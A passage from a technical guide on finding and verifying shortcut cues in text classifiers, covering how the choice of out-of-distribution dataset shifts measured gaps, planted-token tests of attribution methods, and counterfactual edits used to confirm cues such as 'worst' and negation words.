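Haraguchi and colleagues scored their patterns on one OOD dataset for each task, ANLI for inference and Amazon reviews for sentiment. Different datasets would have changed every score except IID precision, because generality and the OOD gap are averages over the OOD inputs that contain the trigger. The OOD gap is the model's score on those inputs minus its score on the whole dataset, and switching datasets can change it from negative to positive even when the model stays the same.

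### One model, two datasets

This example reuses the pattern "waiting" → negative in a sentiment model trained on tweets, but with only two labels and new invented figures. The model correctly classifies 72% of positive reviews and 72% of negative ones. When a review contains "waiting", the model is more likely to predict negative, so it correctly classifies 90% of the negative reviews but only 40% of the positive ones.

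An analyst scores the pattern on two datasets, each with 200 reviews that contain "waiting". In the restaurant reviews, most of these complain about slow service, and 180 are negative. The model correctly labels 162 of the negative reviews and 8 of the 20 positive ones. In the book reviews, people write things like "I've been waiting years for this sequel", and only 60 are negative. The model correctly labels 54 of the negative reviews and 56 of the 140 positive ones.

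| | Restaurant reviews | Book reviews | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "waiting" reviews that are negative | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Generality (g) | 87 | 69 | 78 |
| Accuracy on "waiting" reviews | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| OOD gap in accuracy | +13 points | −17 points | −2 points |
| Flagged at −5 points? | No | Yes | No |

The model treats positive reviews the same way in both datasets, and does the same with negative reviews. Only the proportion of positive to negative reviews differs. The shortcut in the tweets also holds in restaurant reviews, so relying on "waiting" raises the model's score there.

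A company that will only process restaurant reviews could reasonably leave this pattern alone. But the +13 doesn't show that the model ignores "waiting" or indicate how the model will do on books. Pooling the datasets is even worse, because the gain on one cancels most of the loss on the other.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example using ColoredMNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in which the experimenter controls how strongly colour correlates with the label. It reports that standard methods kept high accuracy on two groups of digits with correlations of +90% and +80%, but did poorly on a group at −90%. Adding a fourth group at +70% left the worst score far from the median, while adding one at −80% instead brought the two much closer together. The improvement depended on the direction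 of the correlation in the extra group, not on the number of groups.

### Shortcuts that several datasets share

Text datasets can share shortcuts because people often build them in similar ways. The best evidence comes from extractive question answering, in which a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. The usual training set is SQuAD, for which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

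*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measured reliance on known shortcuts without OOD data. One such shortcut is choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each question in SQuAD's validation set, a program counts the words between the correct answer and the nearest question word. It then splits the questions at a threshold, here seven words, and compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. A model that relies on closeness should do worse when the answer is further away.

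To allow for chance, the program draws 800 questions from each group, 100 times over. It takes a low estimate for the better group (the 2.5th percentile) and a high estimate for the worse group (the 97.5th), and reports the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. This deliberately cautious method understates the real gap by about 5 points when accuracy is near 85%, so a gap smaller than that would usually be reported as zero. But the program also tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the largest result, which raises the reported figure.

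Questions with distant answers may also be harder for people. To check this, Mikula and colleagues scored human annotators against one another on the same groups. The groups differed considerably in natural difficulty for only one of the seven features, answer length, and it affected most models about as much as it affected people. They also warn that a model's measured reliance can fall because the model gets worse on the easy group, so accuracy on the harder group needs reporting too.

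They then trained the same RoBERTa model on four datasets in turn and measured each version on SQuAD. The model learned each of its SQuAD shortcuts from at least one other dataset too. Training on TriviaQA made all of these shortcuts stronger. Only AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, reduced every shortcut that exceeded the human level.

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) supports this with a different measure, the number of bits needed to communicate the answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. Fewer bits mean a dataset is easier to learn. The paper compared shortcuts based on the answer's position, matching words and the type of answer. Position made the data easiest to learn in both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, which contains real search queries, except for RoBERTa on SQuAD.

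If the training data and the OOD data share a shortcut, a model's OOD score may rise for reasons other than reduced reliance on it. Mikula and colleagues tried to stop a BERT model from preferring nearby answers by training it to be less confident on examples where this shortcut works. Its F1 rose by an average of 2.8 points on three OOD datasets, and by 7.5 on NaturalQuestions, but its measured reliance on the shortcut also rose, by 1.1 points. They ran each experiment only once, so the 1.1-point rise could be noise, but there is no sign that the OOD gain came from relying less on the shortcut.

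### How well OOD scores track known shortcuts

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, asked whether OOD accuracy can identify the models that rely least on shortcuts. They took ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them popular downloads and five that they trained themselves. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five OOD datasets, then ranked them again by reliance on five known shortcuts:

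- the answer is close to words from the question
- the answer contains words from the question
- the answer and the question have rare keywords in common
- the answer has a particular length
- the answer is the first name, place or other entity of the type that the question asks for

For each shortcut, they use the method of Mikula and colleagues to split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't. They describe their measure as the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups, but the published algorithm subtracts one accuracy from the other without dividing, so the figures may be percentage points. At the accuracies these models reach on SQuAD, the two calculations would differ by less than a quarter.

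To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and if two rankings have no ties,

τ = (C − D)/45,

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ near 0. The middle column of the table compares accuracy on each dataset with average reliance on the shortcuts, so a high value means that the more accurate models tend to rely on shortcuts less. The last column gives the average reliance of a large RoBERTa model trained on that dataset and measured on SQuAD.

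| Dataset | Rank correlation when used for testing (τ) | Reliance of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (IID) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

The paper reports two of these correlations inconsistently. A chart gives 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA, but a later table gives 0.87 and 0.78. The values above are from the chart and match a recalculation from the ranks in the paper.

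Testing on NaturalQuestions or SearchQA would reveal less about shortcuts than testing on SQuAD's own validation set. If there were no real relationship, τ across ten models would fall between about −0.5 and 0.5 roughly 95% of the time, so neither dataset's correlation is clearly above zero. The differences at the top of the table are too small to interpret. SQuAD and NewsQA are only 0.05 apart, and reversing the order of one pair of models changes τ by about 0.04.

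The results for NaturalQuestions and SearchQA stay weak even without answer length, the shortcut most mixed up with natural difficulty. NaturalQuestions has a τ of −0.47 with answer length, but leaving that shortcut out and recalculating from the printed ranks gives only 0.18 for NaturalQuestions and 0.11 for SearchQA. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the text is the cause. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and those in NaturalQuestions contain references, so a test on either may mostly measure how well a model handles this formatting.

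An OOD dataset with a good overall correlation may still not identify the best model. ELECTRA-large relied on the shortcuts least, with an average of 3.61, but SearchQA was the only OOD dataset on which it ranked first, and SearchQA ordered the ten models poorly overall. T5-large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, although its average of 4.65 was 29% higher than ELECTRA-large's (the paper's text gives 23%).

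The last column of the table again suggests that datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. Some of that difference could arise because SQuAD is unfamiliar text for the TriviaQA model, and unfamiliarity may hurt most on questions that are already hard. TriviaQA was also the best of the datasets for testing, so a dataset can be useful for detecting shortcuts even if models trained on it rely on them.

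A dataset isn't necessarily a good test for shortcuts just because it differs from the training data, and this warning also applies to the OOD gap of Haraguchi and colleagues. However, these results don't measure how well the OOD gap works. Štefánik and colleagues compare the overall accuracy of different models, while the OOD gap compares inputs with and without a trigger for a single model. Štefánik and colleagues also had to know the shortcuts in advance.

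### Two tests of one cue

A dataset can also make a shortcut look more severe than it is. Joshi and colleagues show this with lexical overlap, the tendency to predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They fine-tuned two models on MNLI and tested each on two datasets. One was HANS, which was built from templates to test for this cue. The other was a set of MNLI validation pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. A model that relies on overlap should do well on both datasets when the answer is entailment and badly when it isn't.

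| Model | Test | Accuracy on entailment | Accuracy on non-entailment | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% | 86.3 |
| BERT-base | MNLI, high overlap | 96.4% | 82.5% | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI, high overlap | 97.1% | 93.6% | 3.5 |

For RoBERTa-large, the gap is 43.7 points on one test and 3.5 on the other, so the choice of test could determine whether a reader considers the shortcut serious or ignores it.

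The tests differ in more than overlap. Many non-entailment pairs in HANS depend on grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers" or the adverb in "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model that had never learned how "probably" changes a sentence's meaning would fail on pairs like the second even if it did not use overlap. Joshi and colleagues argue that this problem is hard to avoid for any cue that is necessary but not sufficient for a label, because the tester has to change the words around the cue.

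The MNLI pairs probably err in the other direction. Up to a fifth of the words in a hypothesis can be new, and one of them may be "not". A model could then use the negation shortcut to label the pair a contradiction, and it would appear not to rely on overlap. Crowd workers wrote these pairs in the same way as the training data, so cues from the training data still work on them. In both tests, BERT-base relies on overlap more than RoBERTa-large does, and that comparison is more reliable than any of the four gaps alone.

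### Selecting and comparing datasets

The analyst first compares each trigger's label distribution in the candidate dataset with that in the training data, by counting the correct labels of the inputs that contain the trigger. If 90% of the inputs containing "waiting" are negative in both, the candidate dataset can hardly show whether the word misleads the model.

The most useful inputs are counterexamples, which contain the trigger but have a correct label different from the one the pattern predicts. Haraguchi and colleagues require at least 100 inputs with the trigger, whatever their labels. In the invented example, the restaurant reviews would meet that requirement with 200 such inputs, but only 20 of them are counterexamples. The model's accuracy on those 20 is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 21 points either way. The book reviews have 140 counterexamples, which narrows the interval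 to about 8 points either way. A minimum number of counterexamples would therefore be a better filter than a minimum number of inputs with the trigger.

Several OOD datasets are better than one, ideally built in different ways. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends multiple test sets for image classifiers, to make OOD evaluation more precise. For natural language inference, SNLI, MNLI and ANLI would be a poor combination, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in all three to fit a given label. A quick check is to train a classifier on only the hypotheses in the training data and test it on each candidate dataset. If it beats the majority-class baseline on a dataset, some cues from the training hypotheses still work there.

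Another check, used in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, compares IID and OOD accuracy across many models. Models with higher IID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Harmful shortcuts should weaken this pattern, because using them can raise a model's IID accuracy while lowering its OOD accuracy. The paper concludes that many popular OOD datasets don't contain the changes in spurious correlations they are supposed to test.

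The pattern is a reason to look more closely at a dataset, but not enough to reject it, because better models can be both more accurate and less reliant on shortcuts. In the experiment by Štefánik and colleagues, models that did better on SQuAD also tended to rely on shortcuts less. Accuracy on TriviaQA ranked the models much as accuracy on SQuAD did (τ = 0.76, computed from the printed ranks), but it still had the highest correlation with reliance.

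Matching removes the effect of the label mix. For each correct label k, let aₖ be the model's accuracy on inputs with the trigger and bₖ its accuracy on inputs without it. The analyst chooses weights wₖ that sum to 1, uses the same ones for every dataset, and calculates

matched gap = Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ).

In the invented example, the difference is 90 − 72 = +18 points for negative reviews and 40 − 72 = −32 for positive ones. With equal weights, the matched gap is −7 points for both restaurants and books, so the two datasets no longer give contradictory results. The −32 is more informative because it shows that the model does worse on positive reviews. This calculation works for accuracy but not for F1.

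Difficulty is harder to match. The analyst can compare inputs of similar length, subject and source, and check whether people also make more mistakes or disagree more often on inputs with the trigger. Another model's errors are a poor measure of difficulty if it was trained on the same data, because it may have the same shortcut. Matching on its errors would then pair inputs it gets wrong because of the trigger with inputs it gets wrong for other reasons, and the gap between inputs with and without the trigger would shrink or vanish.

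A known shortcut can serve as a control. If an NLI model is known to overuse "never", a dataset on which "never" shows no gap is probably a poor place to look for unknown triggers. A dataset that passes this test may still not reveal other shortcuts. For example, Štefánik and colleagues found that NewsQA has a τ of 0.58 with reliance on shared words but only 0.09 with reliance on answer length.

The final report should give the results for each dataset separately. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling different kinds of OOD examples can produce accuracy on the line, much as pooling leaves a gap of only −2 points in the invented example. Even one dataset may mix different kinds of examples, so the paper's method, OODSelect, searches within a dataset for coherent subsets.

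For each trigger, a reader needs the number of counterexamples, the raw gap and the matched gap in every dataset, including those where the rule flagged nothing. If the raw gaps differ between two datasets but the matched gaps are similar, the label mix explains the difference. If the matched gaps also differ, the word may have different uses in the two datasets, or one dataset may be harder in a way that the matching did not control for.

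### Generating the data with a language model

Haraguchi and colleagues point out that two datasets for the same task are hard to find for some tasks and for languages with few resources. They suggest, but did not try, having a large language model write the OOD examples, either freely or with instructions to follow a particular distribution.

The main advantage of generating data with a language model is control over how often a word appears with each label. The model could write hundreds of pairs with "soon" in the hypothesis, divided equally between the three labels, which would supply the counterexamples that natural datasets often lack. Generating pairs without this constraint is less promising, because a language model has learned from human writing and may well use "never" in contradictions as often as crowd workers do. The generated data would then contain the same shortcut, so its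 label distributions need the same check as any other dataset's.

Wrong labels are a bigger danger. A language model asked to write an entailed hypothesis containing "never" may produce one that isn't entailed, and this is more likely when the trigger and the label make an unusual pair. Suppose a two-label classifier's true accuracy is 90% with or without the trigger, but 15% of the generated labels are wrong when the trigger is present and 5% when it is absent. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction is scored as an error and an incorrect one as correct. If labeling errors and classifier errors are independent, measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% with the trigger and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% without it. The gap is −8 points, enough to flag a word that has no effect on the classifier's true accuracy.

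People therefore need to check the labels by labeling a sample of the inputs themselves, without seeing the intended labels, and to do this separately for inputs with and without the trigger. In a language with few resources, qualified checkers may be scarce and the language model's writing is likely to be weaker, so the method is least dependable in one of the situations Haraguchi and colleagues proposed it for.

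Generated text may also differ from natural text in length, vocabulary and phrasing, which can cause classifier errors, as the grammar of HANS does. A sensible first test would be to generate data for a task that already has good OOD datasets and check whether it reveals the same triggers with similar matched gaps. Even if it does, the trigger's prevalence and the shortcut's overall effect on performance have to be measured on natural text, because the prompt determines how common the trigger is in generated data.

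## Verify that the model uses the trigger

A trigger can have a large gap on well-chosen data without causing any of the model's errors, because the word may tend to appear in difficult text. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure for validating the shortcuts they discover. They instead checked whether their method found cues that earlier researchers had reported. It found "never" → contradiction, which is reassuring, but this check can't validate a new pattern such as "soon" → neutral.

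The extraction method and the triggers it finds need separate tests. An analyst can test the method by planting a shortcut, an artificial cue whose effect is known in advance, in a model's training data and checking whether the method finds it. To test a trigger, the analyst can edit real inputs that contain it and see how the prediction changes.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, provide a protocol for the first kind of test. They take a real dataset, such as film reviews, and invent tokens that don't occur in it. They copy some of the reviews, insert the invented tokens at random positions, and set each label by a fixed rule, whatever the review says. These synthetic examples make the dataset 20% larger. If we call the invented tokens A, B and C, the three rules are:

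- Single token: A means label 0, and B means label 1.
- Token in context: A and B have the same meanings, but only if C is also present.
- Ordered pair: A and B are both present, and the label is 0 if A comes first and 1 if B does.

The last two rules imitate cues such as "3 out of 10", where no single piece reveals the label. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also add one of the tokens to some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that the token alone does not predict it.

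They then verify that the model has learned the rule by running two tests on texts that all contain the shortcut. A model trained on the mixed data should label nearly all of them correctly, which would show that it applies the rule to new text. A model trained only on the original data should do no better than chance, which would show that nothing else in these texts predicts the label. The BERT models with planted shortcuts scored at least 99.7%, and those without scored 50%.

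Next, each attribution method ranks the tokens of every text by importance. If the shortcut has k tokens and D is the set of test texts, then

precision at k = (1/|D|) Σ |top k tokens of x ∩ planted tokens of x| / k,

where the sum runs over the texts x in D. A method that places one token of a pair in its top two and the other further down scores 0.5 for that text. The second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The best possible mean rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

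### Gradients against Integrated Gradients

A token's gradient has one number for each number in its embedding. The simplest successful method in the experiment scores a token by the L2 norm of its gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers. Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, and Bastings and colleagues tried several, including an embedding of zeros and the embedding of the mask token. The table gives their results for BERT as precision, with the mean rank in brackets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and the toxicity data consists of Wikipedia comments.

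| Data and shortcut | Gradient length | Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.71 (2) | 0.29 (16) |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 (2) | 0.58 (13) | 0.58 (17) |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 (2) | 0.71 (6) | 0.31 (24) |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.59 (105) |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 (2) | 0.62 (110) | 0.35 (213) |
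| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 (2) | 0.61 (82) | 0.50 (190) |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 (1) | 0.69 (4) | 0.41 (33) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 (2) | 0.50 (63) | 0.43 (88) |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 (2) | 0.47 (40) | 0.47 (69) |

Gradient length found nearly every planted token. Integrated Gradients matched it only for single tokens in IMDB, and only with the mask baseline. For pairs, it often ranked one token high and the other low. Using 1,000 points instead of 100 between the baseline and the input hardly helped.

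This is surprising, because Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix the misleading gradients of a model that is already certain of its answer. But in a two-label classifier, certainty at the final step shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor. This makes the scores smaller without changing their order, which is all that matters here.

Small choices can also make the simple method much less precise. Averaging the numbers in each gradient, which lets positive and negative values cancel, cut its precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Results also depend on the type of model. On LSTMs, an older kind of network, Integrated Gradients found single tokens almost perfectly, while gradient length scored only about 0.5 for pairs. All these figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

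### Consequences for input reduction

Input reduction masks the lowest-scoring tokens first, so a badly ranked shortcut token is masked early. Suppose a 200-token review contains a planted two-token shortcut whose second token ranks 110th. The program reaches that token when 110 tokens remain. If masking it changes the label, the recorded trigger contains all 110 tokens. Otherwise, the trigger will lack half of the shortcut. A 110-token trigger will almost never have the 100 OOD matches that Haraguchi and colleagues require, so the filter will remove it. Most of the patterns they report have one or two words, possibly in part because combinations are ranked poorly.

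It is hard to judge how much this affects their results, because their paper doesn't specify a baseline and they used RoBERTa models with three labels, while Bastings and colleagues used BERT with two. Invented tokens that determine the label are also an unusually clear cue. Real words predict labels less reliably, and models have already learned them in pretraining.

Replacing Integrated Gradients with gradient length is easy to try. Because a length is never negative, a word that counts against the label can still rank near the top, which might keep pairs such as "don't" and "like" together. However, irrelevant praise in a negative review may also rank near the top.

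The most direct test is to plant tokens in the training data of a copy of the model, run the whole extraction, and count how often the recorded trigger exactly matches the planted one. Other common tests of attribution are less informative about input reduction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes several, which measure different things. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and Integrated Gradients passes it by design. Another keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Input reduction would pass this test automatically because it returns the last set of words that kept the label.

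### Planted names and false alarms

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews as a more natural cue. They put one name into positive reviews and another into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. They then trained GPT-2, a small text-generating model, to label reviews as positive or negative. When they put the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. Putting the "positive" actor's name into negative ones lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%.

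They then looked for the parts of the network that were responsible. The program runs the model on a review with the planted name, replaces the output of one internal component with the output that component gives for a neutral name, and measures the change in the prediction. Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in late layers. Switching off such heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than a point. Almost all of the remaining loss came from the "positive" actor in negative reviews.

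Eshuijs and colleagues also built an attribution method that traces the output of these heads back to the input tokens. Both this method and LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on thousands of altered copies of the input, separated the planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients did. But they tested only names in film reviews, and they warn that the new method may highlight a full stop if the model has gathered the sentence's meaning at that token.

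Planted shortcuts can be used to measure how often a method misses a real cue. Testing whether it also reports cues that aren't there requires data with no cue to find. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random token sequences with random labels. The models performed at chance level, as expected, but all six attribution methods still favoured particular tokens or positions more than random noise would explain. For example, when Integrated Gradients was applied to ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, it favoured full stops.

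Some of these preferences may be real, because the trained models could have picked up accidental patterns. But the methods disagreed about the same model, so at least some of the bias came from the methods, and a high rank doesn't prove that a model uses a word. In BERT, the position bias appeared mostly towards the end of the input. The hypothesis comes last in an NLI classifier's input, so a similar bias in RoBERTa could help explain why Haraguchi and colleagues found most of their triggers in the hypothesis.

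Tracing predictions back to training documents has similar problems. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trained language models on invented facts and found that redundant documents and distractors made the true sources harder to identify. Scoring each document by its highest-scoring tokens, instead of averaging over all its tokens, raised the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

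### Screening on counterexamples

To test individual cues, *UNMASK* starts with a cheap screen. For each cue and its associated label, the program selects real examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. It measures how often the model wrongly predicts the associated label there, and compares this with the rate on examples without the cue. If the two rates are r₁ and r₀, from n₁ and n₀ examples, and r is the rate in both groups combined, the test statistic is

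z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)).

Suppose a model predicts contradiction for 60 of 500 non-contradictions that contain a negation (12%) and 168 of 2,800 that don't (6%). Then z is about 4.9, well above the 2.33 needed for the screen's threshold of p < 0.01.

All ten MNLI cues passed this screen on both BERT and RoBERTa. But like the OOD gap, the screen can't rule out another cause, so the program also edits the text.

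### Removing the cue

GPT-4o rewrites each example to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. It is instructed not to swap the cue for a synonym. The program then reruns the cue's code to check that the cue is gone. To check that the label is still correct, a second model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on its earlier attempts.

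For each accepted edit, the program calculates

change = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text).

It counts a cue as exploited if the average change is below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. With n pairs, the t-statistic is the average change divided by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the changes. Pairing compares each text with itself, so differences in difficulty between texts don't affect the result.

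The program confirmed nine of the ten MNLI cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model. The average changes below are for BERT.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Average change (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than 50% word overlap | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
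| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
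| "There" or a form of "to be" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a cue's correlation in the data is a poor guide to the size of its effect on the model. The overlap cues have some of the lowest odds ratios but the largest effects. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed on both models.

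This failure leaves the cue unconfirmed. *UNMASK* presents it as consistent with the models not using the cue, but the evidence for that is weak. The average change of −7.4 points is larger than for two cues that the program confirmed on BERT. Because the cue is rare, the test had only 27 pairs, and p was 0.113 in the BERT run for which *UNMASK* gives details. *UNMASK* puts the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%, which corresponds to a significance level of 0.05. At the 0.01 level in the decision rule, the chance is only about 15%, so the test would probably have missed the cue even if BERT used it.

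RoBERTa's three additional failures are more informative, because the edits changed its predictions by less than 3 points in every run, while the same edits changed BERT's by 7 to 10 points. A cue in the training data can therefore affect one model and barely affect another, so an analyst has to repeat the test for each model.

### How much of the change comes from the cue

One MNLI pair often contains several cues, and GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once. The program credits the whole change to each cue it removed. Suppose a hypothesis contains two cues for contradiction. Removing only the first would lower the model's probability by 15 points, removing only the second would lower it by 5, and removing both would lower it by 20. The program would record −20 for each cue. *UNMASK* therefore describes its figures as upper bounds on each cue's own contribution.

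Removing a cue on its own can lead to a different conclusion than removing it together with other cues. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, removing interjections together with other cues lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 24.3 points. When the edits removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.068). *UNMASK* did not run this stricter test on MNLI.

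Edits that change the correct label can also inflate the effect. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had preserved the label, 45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for CivilComments. If a model ignored the cue but correctly lowered its probability by 80 points on the 10% of MNLI edits that changed the label, the average change would be −8 points, about as large as several of the confirmed effects. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the five doubtful MNLI edits were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". RoBERTa's predictions also barely changed on the same edits for three of the cues, so changed labels can't have had much effect there.

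The effect may also be inflated because the examples came from MNLI's training data. The models had already seen the original wording with its correct label, so they may be more confident about it than about any rewritten version. A control would be to rewrite the same pairs just as heavily while keeping the cue, and subtract the change this produces. *UNMASK* reports no such control.

Some edits may understate the effect instead. In the paper's worked example, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown". The code checks for "can't" and "no" but not "cannot", so it counts the negation as removed. If the model treats "cannot" like "no", the cue is still present and the prediction might hardly change. Because of edits like this, the result isn't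 a strict upper bound.

Machine-written edits are also less reliable for cues that code can't check. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of misinformation detectors, had experts compare pairs of texts that a language model had written to differ in one attribute. It concludes that language models can insert explicit cues, such as tone and word choice, but fail to insert implicit ones, such as the writer's age or gender.

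### The dispute over "worst"

Haraguchi and colleagues list "worst" → negative as a shortcut, but *UNMASK* seems to contradict them. *UNMASK* kept ten lists of opinion words for each of two film-review datasets and had enough examples to test five lists in SST-2 and eight in IMDB. None of the tested lists met the criteria for an exploited shortcut. The average change was −0.26 points in SST-2 and −0.67 in IMDB, and no individual test was significant even at the 0.05 level. "Worst" appears in two of the ten IMDB lists. One of those two matches almost half of the negative reviews, so that list was almost certainly among the eight tested.

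*UNMASK* tested BERT models trained on film reviews, with one training run each, while Haraguchi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on tweets. Both results could be true even for a single model, because the experiments measured different things.

Removing "worst" while keeping the meaning tests whether the model depends on that word. For example, "This is the worst film of the year" could become "No film this year is as bad". If the model still predicts negative, it doesn't need "worst" to make that prediction. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so they usually contain plenty of other evidence.

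The OOD gap is evidence about whether "worst" outweighs its context. A crude model might add up the positive and negative expressions in a review and give extra weight to strong criticism, however it is worded. The edit above would leave this model's prediction unchanged, so the model would pass the removal test. But it might still label "The worst thing about this phone is the box, and I love everything else" as negative. The removal test wouldn't reveal this mistake if the program edits only reviews whose label agrees with the cue, as it did for MNLI.

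Measuring changes in probability can also hide a large effect when a model is very confident. Removing evidence worth 3 units of log-odds reduces the odds of the label by a factor of 20, but if the model starts at 99.9%, the probability falls only to about 98.0%. That fall is smaller than the required 3 points. Measuring log-odds would avoid this problem. The problem probably doesn't fully explain the sentiment results, though, because a small but consistent fall should still have been statistically significant in some of the tests.

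*UNMASK* argues that a null result should be expected because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. Its toxicity results make this hard to accept. Insults such as "idiot" are as relevant to toxicity as "worst" is to sentiment, yet removing them produced the largest change of any CivilComments cue, −66.8 points on BERT. The removal test measures how much a model depends on particular wording, but it can't determine whether the model is right to use that wording as evidence.

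### Keeping the word and changing the context

As with "good", settling the dispute takes an edit that keeps "worst" but changes the context so that the correct label is no longer negative. The new context can cause errors of its own, so each text needs a partner that gives the same opinion without "worst", as in these invented reviews:

| Correct label | With "worst" | Without "worst" |
|---|---|---|
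| Negative | "This is the worst phone I've owned. It died in a week." | "I've never owned a phone as bad as this. It died in a week." |
| Positive | "The worst thing about this phone is the dented box. I love it." | "My only complaint about this phone is the dented box. I love it." |

The top row is the kind of comparison that *UNMASK* makes. The bottom row tests the claim of Haraguchi and colleagues. If the model is right without "worst" and wrong with it, the word outweighs its context. If the model is right both times, it has combined the word with the rest of the review correctly. If it is wrong both times, the problem isn't specific to "worst" but could still be a shortcut based on negative wording in general. A third version without the criticism of the box would help show whether that is the cause.

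A single pair proves little, so an analyst might write 200 positive reviews, each with and without "worst". Suppose the model gets 30 of them wrong only with the word and 6 wrong only without it. If the word had no effect, the error in each of these 36 pairs would be equally likely to occur in either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 time in 10,000. In this example, adding the word lowers the model's accuracy on these reviews by 12 percentage points.

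The analyst can start with real reviews that use "worst" in a positive or neutral context, remove the word, and check whether the model's errors disappear. Such reviews are probably rare, so the analyst may have to write most of the pairs. People should check the labels of both versions without seeing the model's predictions.

Eshuijs and colleagues used a similar design. They put the "negative" actor into positive reviews, and the name often outweighed the rest of the text. They could swap names without changing the correct label because an actor's name doesn't indicate a film's quality. "Worst" does express an opinion, so a writer has to make sure that the rest of the review clearly overrides it. The RoBERTa model trained on tweets and the BERT models trained on film reviews should be tested in the same way, since a difference between the models could also explain why the published results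 disagree.

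## Apply the method to large generative models

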